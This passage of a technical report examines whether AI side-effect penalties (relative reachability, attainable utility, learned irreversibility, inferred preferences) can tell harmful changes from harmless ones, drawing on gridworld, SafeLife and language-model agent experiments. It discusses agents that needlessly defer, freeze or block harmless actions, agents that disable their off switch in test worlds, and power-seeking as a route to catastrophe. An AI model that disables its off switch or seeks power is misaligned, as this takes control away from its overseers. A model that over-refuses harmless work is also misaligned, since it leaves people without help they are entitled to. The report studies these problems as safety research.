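The argument proves that the two penalties are equal, but not that they are large. Both could be 1/2, as under relative reachability, or both could be 0. A measure can therefore assign no penalty for the worthless cup, as long as it assigns none for the vase.

The argument also requires the two objects to be interchangeable, and few real objects are. Suppose the robot can make coffee only with an intact cup. Swapping the labels would then produce a different room, where making coffee requires a vase, so a value-agnostic measure could assign different penalties to breaking the cup and breaking the vase.

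Even when the measure distinguishes the two objects, it may give the larger penalty for breaking the worthless one. Suppose the vase is fixed to a shelf, while the robot can carry the intact cup to any of the ten positions. If we count the broken cup as a single condition, the cup has 11 possible conditions and the room has 10 × 2 × 11 = 220 states. Breaking the vase rules out half of them, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. Breaking the cup, which the owner was about to throw away, leaves only 20 states, for a penalty of 200/220, or about 0.91.

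A defender of value-agnostic measures therefore has to show that precious objects usually play a larger part in other processes than worthless ones. Two of the replies to Armstrong amount to arguments for this.

### The cost of replacement

Michael Cohen argued in the same thread that most goals don't depend on particular atoms. For most goals, kicking over the bucket and then refilling it with an identical mixture of salts would bring the agent back to about where it started. For a goal that required the mixture, the loss would be roughly the cost of making it again. An AUP agent should then take more care with an expensive mixture than with a cheap one. If the mixture had few economic uses, its loss would affect fewer goals, which would reduce the penalty further. None of this requires information about human preferences. Cohen was very unsure whether AUP works in this intuitive way.

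Suppose it does, and that the agent has $100 to spend on any one of 100 auxiliary goals. Each goal's attainable utility is the share of the money left after the agent buys what the goal needs. Thirty of the goals need the contents of the bucket, and a new batch of the industrial mixture costs $20. Kicking over the mixture lowers the attainable utility of each of those thirty goals from 1 to 0.8, so the average penalty is 30 × 0.2/100 = 0.06. The last column of the table adds one goal that requires the exact molecules now in the bucket.

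| Water in the bucket | Cost of an equivalent for the 30 goals | Penalty with 100 goals | Penalty with the extra goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Balanced for industry | $20 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| From the husband's last bath | $0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Cohen's reply works well for the case of the industrial owner. The mixture differs from ordinary water in that other projects depend on it and replacing it takes work.

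The measure fails for the bereaved owner because water from the pool serves all thirty goals as well as the bathwater does. Adding a goal about the exact molecules produces a penalty, but ordinary water gets the same one, since its molecules are just as irreplaceable. To protect only the bathwater, the designer would have to list a goal about that particular water and leave out the corresponding goals for other buckets.

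The reply can also overprotect things that are useful in principle but unwanted. If the factory no longer makes the product that required the mixture, spilling the mixture may harm nobody, but the penalty is still 0.06 unless the agent's list of goals changes with the factory's plans.

### Differences with large consequences

Donald Hobson proposed looking at what happens next instead of at the water itself. Suppose there are two identical buckets of water, and someone will soon tip one into the pool anyway, while the other will go into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salts are slightly wrong. A robot that spills the second bucket and refills it from the pool has changed very little so far, but it will cause an explosion.

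Hobson's sketch compares the world with what it would have been had the robot done nothing, using only descriptions that are good for predicting the future. The total energy of a solar system is a good description, and so, for a while, are the positions and velocities of its largest bodies. A scrambled code calculated from the position of every object is a very bad one because it soon becomes almost useless for prediction. The robot has one hour to act and a second hour in which it could reverse the action. An action counts as reversible if, by the end, the robot could bring all the good descriptions close to what they would otherwise have been. Many good descriptions include whether a reactor works, but not a small difference in the pool's salts. The robot may therefore tip the ordinary bucket but not the one meant for the reactor.

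Hobson later suggested simpler rules, such as forbidding the robot to knowingly affect large amounts of energy. The robot could still move around, since any step is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one. But if it worked out that a particular twitch of its elbow would cause a hurricane, the rule would forbid that twitch. This would solve much of the problem that air molecules caused for reachability.

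The rules work less well for objects in a house. Hobson noted that a rock's crystal structure predicts its structure a year later, so it can be part of quite a good description. By the same reasoning, the position of dust in a crack can also be part of one. The prediction rule therefore has the same trouble with lasting but trivial details as a description limited to slow variables.

The energy rule ignores the dust, but it also ignores most of what people treasure. Burning a five-gram letter releases roughly 75,000 joules, while burning a kilogram of charcoal at a barbecue releases about 30 million. The rule therefore gives the barbecue 400 times as much weight, even if the letter is the only one its owner has from a dead parent. It also gives the bathwater no special weight, because spilling it releases no more energy than spilling any other bucket of water.

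Armstrong objected that people's ideas of what is "acceptably similar" don't match physical similarity. Someone who needs any liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the bathwater, but the bereaved owner would accept no substitute. Hobson answered that the proposal depended on future consequences, not on human judgment. That is true, but for the same reason the proposal cannot protect the bathwater, whose loss may have no large consequence except the owner's grief. Hobson called the proposal a rough sketch and would not have been surprised if nothing like it worked.

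### The owner's reaction

The owner's grief may affect the robot. In discussing his 2018 proposal, Turner argued that AUP, although value-agnostic by design, is somewhat sensitive to human values because people can switch the agent off. An action that would make them more likely to do so changes how well the agent can achieve its auxiliary goals.

The owner's reaction can separate two otherwise identical buckets. Suppose the robot can achieve every auxiliary goal if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. If the bereaved owner learned that the bathwater was lost, there is a 0.3 probability that they would switch the robot off, and the robot could not prevent this. Kicking the bucket of bathwater then has an average penalty of 0.3, while kicking the ordinary bucket has none. The label-swapping argument doesn't apply, because the owner responds differently to the two losses and those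 responses are part of the transition structure.

But the penalty depends on the owner finding out. Attainable utility is calculated from the robot's best plan, and for almost any goal that plan would include refilling the bucket from the pool before the owner looked. If the owner could not tell the difference, the penalty would fall to 0 even though the bathwater was gone. The robot must also predict the owner's reaction, so its world model must contain a lot about what the owner values, even if the designer never put that information into the penalty.

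### Preventing only the loss of control

Turner's main reply was that AUP is meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, not to distinguish the buckets. In a later review of his 2018 proposal, published under the name TurnTrout, he called power-seeking the worst part of goal-directed behavior. He argued that unless an agent has an "evil" goal, its main reason to hurt people is to become better able to achieve its own goals. He therefore suggested penalizing increases in that ability, which requires no particular knowledge of human values.

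A value-agnostic measure can penalize disabling the off switch far more than breaking the cup, as one based on random goals did. The label-swapping argument does not refute this, because no relabeling can turn the first action into the second.

Like the single goal of staying active, though, this penalty would not distinguish between the buckets. Losing the water doesn't change the robot's ability to reach the far side of the pool, so the robot would kick all three owners' buckets to save time.

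How much this matters depends on whether preventing power-seeking prevents the worst outcomes. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, also by Turner, proposes that when the best way to pursue an unaligned goal leads to catastrophe, the usual cause is an incentive to seek power. It allows for exceptions. An agent whose best policy is to do nothing may be unaligned without being dangerous, and a goal of harming people for its own sake would be catastrophic for a reason other than power. Even if the conjecture is true, it applies only to catastrophes, so it does not cover the loss of a bucket of bathwater.

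### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Rohin Shah had raised a broader version of the problem in 2018, in comments on TurnTrout's original proposal. Shah thought it hard for an impact measure to be at once objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophic plan) and useful (so that the AI can still do some worthwhile things).

It's easy to meet two of these requirements by giving up the third. Shah gave the example of a constant penalty of 1.01. No task in Turner's proposal could earn more than 1, so if the penalty applies to everything except doing nothing, the agent will never act, and the measure is objective and safe but useless. A penalty of 0 is also objective and lets the agent do anything useful, but it prevents no catastrophes.

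Shah imagined a world in which humanity placed enormous value on being better than machines at games. In that world, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading Go players, would have been a catastrophe. As in the bucket of water example, the physical objects would be the same in the imagined world and the real one. Shah therefore asked how a measure without information about values could permit AlphaGo in one world and forbid it in the other.

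Turner answered that a low-impact agent could beat people at Go and leave them able to win later, for instance by switching the agent off. Someone who wanted humans never to lose would still be worse off, but Turner didn't think human goals took that form. Shah agreed that the example was a bit extreme. Another participant suggested that never causing an instance of extreme suffering was a more plausible goal of the same form.

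The label-swapping argument only partly supports Shah's claim. If "safe" included protecting the vase and "useful" included freedom to break the cup, no objective measure could be safe and useful in the symmetrical room. But Shah was concerned with catastrophes, and extending the proof to them would require a catastrophic plan and a useful one that were as interchangeable as the vase and the cup. Catastrophes affect so many processes that such exact pairs may not exist. Turner said he had yet to see a terrible scenario with a low objective impact.

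Even without an exact pair, a measure may be unable to permit a useful plan while preventing a catastrophic one, because large benefits also affect many processes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that discovers a costless way to capture carbon dioxide while doing another job. It ought to use the discovery, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. One commenter on Turner's list of desirable properties doubted that disasters would stand out by their size. In the commenter's view, people may come to rely on AI in a world that changes ever faster, and gradually lose the ability to steer it, without any single system having a larger impact than its designers intended.

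Shah believed the claim but said that nobody had proved it and that the case for it was not strong enough to convince everyone. Turner warned against treating it as settled because he thought similar beliefs about what was impossible had held back earlier work on impact measures.

Krakovna later sided with Shah. On AXRP in 2021, she said it was "probably not possible" for an impact measure to be both value-agnostic and useful in the intended way. She didn't think it had to be, as long as it needed less information about preferences than learning human values in full. Armstrong had similarly expected in 2019 that a measure would need only part of human values, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a low impact. For example, someone who would never keep a bucket of old bathwater can still understand why its owner wouldn't want a robot to kick it over.

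## What have experiments tested?

No published experiment seems to have given an agent a choice between a harmful irreversible change and a harmless one, as in the room with the vase and the dust. Experiments have shown that reachability and attainable-utility penalties can prevent damage in small test worlds. But in most of those worlds, the only irreversible change the agent could avoid counted as harmful, so a penalty on every irreversible change would have appeared to work perfectly.

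### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each action in each state. It trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 runs.

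Each world had a performance score, hidden from the agent, that reflected what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score. The choice of β therefore used information about the designers' preferences, although the penalties themselves did not. The scores were rescaled so that 1 represents the desired behavior and 0 the behavior each world was meant to expose.

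The Sushi and Vase conveyor-belt worlds described earlier are mainly used to compare baselines. In Sushi, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, agents using the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 because they took the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline, they scored close to 1. Sushi contains an irreversible but harmless change, the customer eating the dish, but the agent doesn't cause it. In Vase, the agent's task is to take the vase off the belt, a change it can reverse.

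Experiments in the Box world compare deviation measures. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move, and a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. Agents penalized using plain unreachability scored 0, the same as an agent with no penalty. Those penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

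Pushing the box to the right is the closest thing in these worlds to a harmless one-way change. The agent can push the box back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the starting state. Unreachability gives both pushes the maximum penalty of 1, whereas relative reachability gives the push to the right a smaller penalty because that push rules out fewer states. But the agent has to push the box somewhere to reach the goal, so the test cannot show whether the agent would avoid a harmless change that its task did not require.

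The Box world also has no owner who wants anything from the box. The corner counts as unsafe because the agent cannot get the box out again. If harm is defined as irreversibility, avoiding an irreversible change is always correct, so the test cannot reveal a false alarm.

### Five gridworlds and thirty random goals

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each with one side effect. In Options, which has the same layout as Box, the agent can push a crate into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a person, and in Correction, it can disable its off switch. In Offset, it can rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt, and in Interference, it can stop a pallet that is moving toward a person. Completing the task earned 1, and causing the side effect subtracted 2 from a hidden score.

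For each run, the AUP agent received 30 random auxiliary goals, and the penalty weight λ was 0.67. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and penalized only decreases in reachability.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
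| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

AUP passed all five tests and relative reachability failed two. However, the last two rows of the table show that AUP also fails Offset when it uses relative reachability's baseline, and fails Correction when it penalizes only decreases, as relative reachability does. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized increases. The table is therefore not evidence that measuring impact by goals works better than measuring it by states.

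Krakovna and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In their off-switch test with the inaction baseline, agents using either measure disabled the switch when the measure penalized only decreases, and left it alone when the measure penalized every change.

Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. They argue that if an agent's abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, it would probably take an enormous number of random goals to include one resembling "don't have side effects". They took the result as support for their view that these abilities are correlated. But these worlds have only dozens of states and one side effect each. Random goals discourage losing access to any states, so avoiding the side effect did not require distinguishing a harmful loss from a harmless one.

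In these tests, finishing the task was irreversible and harmless, yet heavily penalized. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so the penalty is as large as if the agent had destroyed everything. The agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal. At the default setting this is 0.33, so the task reward outweighs the penalty, as it did for the eggs in the omelette, but with λ above 1 the agent never goes to the goal. The large penalty is partly an artifact of how episodes end.

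### One random goal in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells. Some tasks reward it for keeping gray cells alive in marked areas, and one rewards it for removing red cells.

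The side-effect score counts only green cells. It compares their arrangement at the end of an episode with the arrangement they would have had without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

A separate random reward for every state would have been too hard to learn, so the auxiliary reward came from a neural network. The agent first took 100,000 random steps to collect images of the game. The network then learned to compress each image into a single number and roughly reconstruct the image from it. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how to increase it and another 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty.

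On the easiest gray-cell task, AUP's side-effect score was 28 percent of the score for an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. It was 63 percent when there were more green cells, and 39 percent when yellow cells also appeared at random. On the red-cell task, AUP removed only a quarter of the side effects.

The auxiliary reward probably contained little information about which cells mattered. Before compression, the program shrank each image by averaging nearby pixels and kept only brightness, so a green cell and a yellow cell of similar brightness would have looked almost the same. The network then compressed the image to a single number, which cannot record much about individual patterns, and its training favored keeping only what helped reconstruct the image. The paper suggests that destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve. If so, the agent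 may have protected worthless patterns along with the green ones.

The side-effect score tracked only green cells, so it could not detect needless caution about other colors. On the task with more green cells, the AUP agent took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 without the penalty, and earned less reward. These figures don't distinguish useful caution about green cells from needless caution about others. When the penalty weight λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving entirely.

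A cruder penalty in the same experiments shows how much reward an agent can lose through needless caution. It applied to every cell that differed from the starting state. On two of the three tasks without random yellow cells, it protected the green cells better than AUP did, but the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned nothing. Those changes were harmless, but the agent didn't cause most of them, so the problem was mainly the use of the starting state as the baseline.

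SafeLife also has navigation tasks in which the agent must cross either fragile green patterns or robust yellow ones. The paper left these tasks for future work. They resemble the missing comparison between valued and worthless things, but they would test whether an agent can tell fragile patterns from robust ones.

### A learned arrow of time

An agent could also learn from experience which changes are irreversible. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) used data from an agent that moved at random to train a neural network to give each state a number that rises, on average, as time passes. Walking back and forth produces no overall rise, but breaking a vase does, since random behavior never mends one. Rahaman and colleagues proposed penalizing the agent for each rise.

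In a 7 × 7 grid world with several vases, the number stayed level while the agent walked, and it jumped by about the same amount each time a vase broke. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the number rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

The equal jumps follow from one of the training objectives, which rewards a rise of x and subtracts cx², where the constant c stops the number from growing without limit. Since x − cx² is largest at x = 1/(2c), every one-way change produces the same rise in the ideal solution. By this calculation, which is this report's own, the tenth broken vase counts as much as the first, and a broken vase counts in full however much dust the agent has already disturbed. Neither is true of relative reachability. However, the calculation also implies that a disturbed speck of dust counts as much as a broken vase.

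Rahaman and colleagues did include a harmless one-way feature, although the agent didn't cause it. They added a clock to the description of the state. The network learned to rely on the clock, so its output rose at every step whatever the agent did. The jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible. They would have disappeared in the ideal solution of the objective above, because every step is a one-way change when the state includes a clock. Random noise had much less effect because it has no direction in time.

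### Penalties for language-model agents

In 2026, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applied similar ideas to agents built on language models. It replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. After each step, the penalty weight changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm just observed, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment.

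One experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations. Five overseers scored each action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, with a target of 10 percent, the violation rate fell from 21.5 percent to 10.9 percent and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, the violation rate fell from 30 percent to 8.2 percent, and the agent kept 76 percent of its reward. The overseers' instructions described what people value, so the experiment did not test a value-agnostic penalty. The penalty can still raise false alarms, because it penalizes an action that an overseer scores as more honest than the baseline as much as one scored less honest by the same amount.

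A simpler experiment on software repairs allows an estimate of needless caution. About 30 percent of the tasks included an unsafe proposal. The system deferred instead of accepting any proposal in 66.5 percent of tasks with the strictest target and 21.1 percent with the loosest. At the strictest target, it blocked unsafe proposals in about 23 percent of all tasks, so at least 43 percent of tasks must have ended in deferral even though every proposal was safe. This estimate is again this report's own, and it concerns safe proposals in general, not harmless irreversible changes specifically.

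The same paper compares its method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With λ fixed at 0.2, the AUP agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row in winter and visited 19 squares. The agent with the adjustable weight waited at most 12 steps and visited 36 squares, but it did 55 units of harm, compared with 19 for the AUP agent. An adjustable weight helps when the overall danger changes, but like any other change of weight, it would not distinguish the dust from the vase.

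Other systems check directly whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for agents that handle customer requests with software tools. A person first lists which tools can reverse the effects of which others. The gate then blocks any call that changes records unless it finds a sufficiently reliable way to undo the change. Its score measures whether the agent can recover from an action, not whether the action is safe or whether the customer asked for it.

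Kang and colleagues tested six language models on airline, retail and telecom tasks and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and task type. The gate improved the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks it raised the reward of four models by 0.11 to 0.18. On retail tasks it lowered the reward of five of the six models, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213.

The retail losses are consistent with the gate blocking irreversible changes that customers wanted. Kang and colleagues say a mismatch between reversibility and what a task requires could explain the losses, but they don't consider this established. They also warn that task reward does not directly measure how much harm the gate prevented.

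In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) require agents to ask the user before any call that deletes data, reaches other people or moves money, instead of refusing to make it. They count sending an email as irreversible because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. The rule treats deleting a duplicate calendar entry the same as deleting a wedding, but a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary question. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also classifies an agent's actions by whether their effects can be reversed or compensated for, not by whether they are harmful.

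No published rate of false alarms on harmless irreversible actions seems to exist, either for these agents or for the earlier ones in gridworlds.

### The missing test

A direct test would need little more than the room with ten positions. The robot has to cross the room, and its shortest path runs through both the vase and the dust. It loses 1 unit of reward for walking around either one. A hidden score subtracts 10 for a broken vase and nothing for disturbed dust. The experimenter would record how often the robot breaks the vase and how often it needlessly avoids the dust.

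The experimenter would then repeat the test with finer descriptions of the dust. In the finest, disturbed dust can end up in any of 99 arrangements, and the robot can choose which one, as in the broom example. That makes 2,000 states, few enough to calculate reachability exactly.

The predictions below are this report's own. Each penalty has a fixed weight, large enough to protect the vase when the description leaves out the dust. The weights are β = 4 for relative reachability, λ = 50 for a large set of random goals, and λ = 22 for the eleven chosen goals (the ten positions and an intact vase). The robot loses 2 units for each rise in the learned arrow of time.

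| Arrangements of disturbed dust | Relative reachability | Learned arrow of time | AUP, random goals | AUP, chosen goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust left out | Avoids only the vase | Avoids only the vase | Avoids only the vase | Avoids only the vase |
| 1 | Avoids both | Avoids both | Avoids both | Avoids only the vase |
| 9 | Avoids both | Avoids both | Avoids only the dust | Avoids only the vase |
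| 99 | Avoids both | Avoids both | Avoids only the dust | Avoids only the vase |

With random goals, the robot starts breaking the vase when the description becomes finer. At nine arrangements, it loses about 0.25 units for breaking the vase and 2.1 for disturbing the dust. The experimenter should also let each method use its best weight, as Krakovna and colleagues did. If the detours are equally long and the description includes the dust, no weight should make the methods in the first three columns avoid only the vase.

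A second version would test whether disturbing dust can make the added penalty for breaking a vase too small to prevent it. Ten separate specks of dust would lie across the only path, so that the robot has to disturb them all, and the task would be valuable enough to be worth doing. Under relative reachability, breaking the vase would then add only about 0.002 units to the total penalty, and the robot should break it. The other three penalties should still stop the robot from breaking the vase if it adds up its penalties without discounting later ones.

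The last version would change only what the owner values, so that the dust is a treasured sand drawing and the vase is worthless. No robot in the table would behave differently, and the one with the eleven chosen goals would still walk around the vase and ruin the drawing.

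## How can a penalty be made to leave harmless changes alone?

A penalty can ignore the dust and still protect the vase if it includes some information about what people care about. Designers can put that information into the weights of states, the choice of which sets of states count as options, or a measure of how similar two states are. They can also replace arbitrary goals with ones that people are likely to have. A robot can infer what people care about from how they have left a room, or ask them. Each of these methods still penalizes some harmless changes or misses some harmful ones.

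### Weights on states

Relative reachability counts every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state s its own weight, wₛ, which an agent might learn from human feedback. The penalty becomes

d(current; baseline) = Σₛ wₛ · max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The calculations below for weights, sets and similarity are this report's own.

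In the room with forty states, an odd-looking choice of weights can solve the problem. The designer gives no weight to the 20 states with undisturbed dust and 1/20 to each of the others. Disturbing the dust then has no penalty, because the states it makes unreachable have no weight. Breaking the vase makes 10 of the 20 weighted states unreachable, which adds a penalty of 1/2 whether or not the robot has already disturbed the dust.

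This stops working when the robot can choose between two or more arrangements of the swept dust. Let Wⱼ be the total weight of the states with the dust in arrangement j. After sweeping the dust into arrangement j, the robot can never reach a state with a different arrangement, so the penalty is 1 − Wⱼ. This is zero only if arrangement j has all the weight, so at most one arrangement can go unpenalized.

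The penalty for sweeping, averaged over M arrangements of the dust, is at least 1 − 1/M, whatever weights the designer chooses. This minimum is 1/2 for two arrangements and about 0.99 for ninety-nine, while the penalty for breaking the vase is at most 1. If the designer gives all the weight to one arrangement, the robot can sweep without penalty only by leaving the dust in exactly that arrangement.

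### Sets of states

Weights fail here because each state describes everything in the room at once, so no state means only "vase intact". In the room with 99 arrangements of swept dust, the vase is intact in 1,000 of the 2,000 states, each of which also specifies where the dust is.

The sets of states that Krakovna mentioned on AXRP avoid this problem. The undiscounted reachability of a set is the highest probability that the agent ever enters any state in it. Suppose the designer chooses eleven sets, one for each position and one for an intact vase. Sweeping the dust leaves all eleven reachable, so the penalty is 0. Breaking the vase makes one set unreachable, so the penalty is 1/11, whether this happens before or after the sweep. AUP gave the same penalties with eleven chosen goals.

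Grouping states into sets also fixes the problem with the weights. If the designer merges the 99 arrangements into the single condition "swept", the room is back to forty groups of states, and giving no weight to the undisturbed dust works again.

The designer has to choose the sets, and the penalty's information about values comes from this choice. Suppose a designer who knew nothing about the owner included every possible set in the forty-state room, with equal weight. Disturbing the dust would make a set unreachable only if all its members were among the 20 lost states. There are 2²⁰ − 1 such sets out of 2⁴⁰ − 1, or about one in a million. The same number applies to the vase, so the two penalties would be equal and close to zero.

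Krakovna hoped that training might supply suitable sets of features. A household robot that learns to carry out tasks for people should develop internal features for objects such as vases, and a designer could build the penalty from those. She had not tried this and did not know how practical it would be. A cleaning robot would presumably develop a feature for dust too, so someone would still have to remove that feature from the penalty.

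Michael Cohen proposed another source in the discussion of Armstrong's bucket of water. A system could look for high-level features that make people's behavior simple to explain, in that people seem to be pursuing simple functions of those features. The penalty would then apply only to irreversible changes in them. The exact position of a speck of dust explains very little of what anyone does. The proposal relies on observing people, so it would not be value-agnostic, but nobody would have to write the list by hand.

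### Similarity between states

A third version keeps single states but gives partial credit for coming close to them. Krakovna and colleagues define it for large worlds, in which an agent might be unable to reach a particular state but able to reach a similar one. It needs a distance δ between any two states. The undiscounted form is

R(x; s) = maximum over all policies of lim E[e^(−δ(sₜ, s))]

where sₜ is the agent's state after t steps from x, and the limit is taken as t grows. An exact match has distance 0 and counts as 1. A state at distance 1 counts as about 0.37, and one at distance 5 as less than 0.01. If every pair of different states is infinitely far apart, only exact matches count and the formula gives ordinary reachability.

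Suppose that in the forty-state room, disturbed dust is at distance 0.1 from undisturbed dust, a broken vase is at distance 5 from an intact one, and the distances are additive. After disturbing the dust, the robot can still match 20 states exactly. It can come within 0.1 of the other 20, so their reachability falls from 1 to e^(−0.1), about 0.905. Only half the states are affected, so the penalty is half the drop, about 0.05. Breaking the vase instead lowers the reachability of 20 states to e^(−5), about 0.007, so the penalty is about 0.50.

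The penalty here stays small even if the designer describes the dust more finely. If all 100 conditions of the dust are at distance 0.1 from each other, the penalty for the sweep rises to about 0.094, and it cannot exceed 0.096 however many more conditions the designer adds.

| Measure, with 99 arrangements of swept dust | Penalty for the sweep | Penalty for breaking the vase | Added by breaking the vase after the sweep |
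|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, equal weights | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| All weight shared equally by states with swept dust and an intact vase | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Eleven sets of states | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Similarity-based reachability | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Small penalties still accumulate. If each speck is a separate feature at distance 0.1, disturbing fifteen of them incurs a larger penalty than breaking the vase. The scale also has a ceiling. Increasing the broken vase's distance from 5 to 500 raises its penalty only from 0.497 to 0.5, so distance can be used to mark a change as trivial but hardly to separate a serious loss from a catastrophic one.

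The distances 0.1 and 5 now encode the values. If the designer swapped them, the robot would guard the dust and break the vase. A purely physical distance would not reliably rank the changes correctly. If it measured how far particles moved, sweeping dust across the room could count as a larger change than breaking a vase in place. Pool water would be very close to the water from the husband's last bath if the distance measured chemical composition.

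### Preferences in the starting state

Krakovna replied to Armstrong that weights need not come from direct human input, since the starting state already contains evidence about preferences. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for extracting that evidence. A robot usually arrives in a place where people have been living or working. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to break it.

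The method imagines a person, Alice, who acted in the room for T steps before the robot arrived. Her preferences are a list of weights θ on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. The robot sees only the state s₀ that she left behind. For any θ, it can calculate how likely she was to leave that state:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over all histories τ that end in s₀

The calculation assumes that Alice nearly always chooses the best action when it is much better than the others, and acts almost at random when they are all about equally good. The algorithm then searches for the θ that best explains s₀, starting from a mild assumption that all the weights are small. The robot acts on a weighted sum of Alice's inferred preferences and its own task reward.

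Shah and colleagues tested this in gridworlds. In the first, the robot had to reach a purple door, and its task reward did not account for the vase in the way. The method inferred that Alice disliked broken vases, so the robot walked around the vase. It also inferred that she slightly liked standing on carpets, because most routes to her own destination crossed one. That mistake disappeared when the method was not given Alice's starting state and treated every starting state as equally likely.

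Another of these worlds comes close to the missing experiment with the vase and the dust. A toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery every ten steps, and nobody can replenish the supply of batteries. Alice started with two batteries and left one unused, with the train still running. In the harder variant, the robot's task reward covered only reaching the door. With relative reachability, the robot let the train stop, because using the last battery counted as a side effect. With the inferred preferences, the robot delivered the battery. Inferring preferences therefore permitted an irreversible change that relative reachability discouraged. But the change was useful to Alice, so the test did not show how the robot would handle a change that nobody cared about.

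The most revealing test for the dust is a room where the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken, so her behavior provides no evidence about it. The method gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase on its way to the door. Relative reachability protected the vase. When the method treated all of Alice's starting states as possible, some of her routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

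The method would treat dust behind a cupboard the same way. Nobody goes there, so nobody has had a chance to disturb the dust or spare it, and the method would let the robot sweep it up. That is the right result for the dust, but the method would also fail to protect an heirloom in an attic that nobody visits.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often Alice has passed an object and how likely she is to damage objects she doesn't care about. In another of this report's own calculations, suppose she has a 50 percent chance of damaging such an object each time she passes it, and never damages one she cares about. An object is then 1,024 times as likely to survive ten passes if she cares about it as if she doesn't. If she has never passed it, its survival is no evidence either way. The 50 percent figure is unrealistic, because people seldom smash cups at random, even worthless ones.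 A method that assumes they do will wrongly infer that Alice cares about every cup in the kitchen.

A robot also cannot tell from the starting state which of two interchangeable objects people value. If the vase and the cup are both intact, and swapping their names leaves the room and Alice's possible histories unchanged, her behavior is equally good evidence that she values the vase or that she values the cup. The label-swapping argument therefore still applies unless people have left some trace that distinguishes the objects, such as footprints through the dust. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a clean carpet that nobody has walked on. A robot can infer that people have deliberately stayed off it and that it should do the same. By the same reasoning, it could learn to walk around a sand drawing in the middle of a busy room while ignoring dust full of footprints.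 Under the earlier penalties, it could do this only if a designer told it about the drawing.

The footprints help only if the features are right. The specks Alice has walked through are evidence about the rest if the method has one feature for the total number of disturbed specks, but not if each speck has its own feature. Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand and gave the robot a complete model of how its world works. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced the handwritten features with learned ones and had the agent learn to simulate human actions backwards. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, their algorithm reproduced a skill from a single state. MuJoCo is a larger and more realistic setting than a gridworld, but copying a skill is a different problem from deciding which objects may be damaged.

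Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to make agents interfere with other people, because it treats the starting state as a baseline. The toy train example is some evidence against this. The method put no weight on the train's position, which kept changing, so the robot did not try to stop the train. When the robot was instead penalized for every deviation from the starting features, it broke the train immediately. However, the train loses nothing by moving, and a person eating the last piece of sushi would be a harder case.

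Some preferences don't show up in anyone's behavior. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but they did nothing to put it there, so the method would not infer that they care about it.

### Asking which features may change

The robot can also ask a person which changes are allowed. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that sorts the features of its surroundings into three groups. It has permission to change the *free* features and instructions not to change the *locked* ones. It has no instructions about the *unknown* features, and it treats them as locked until someone tells it otherwise. No task reward can justify changing a feature that the robot treats as locked.

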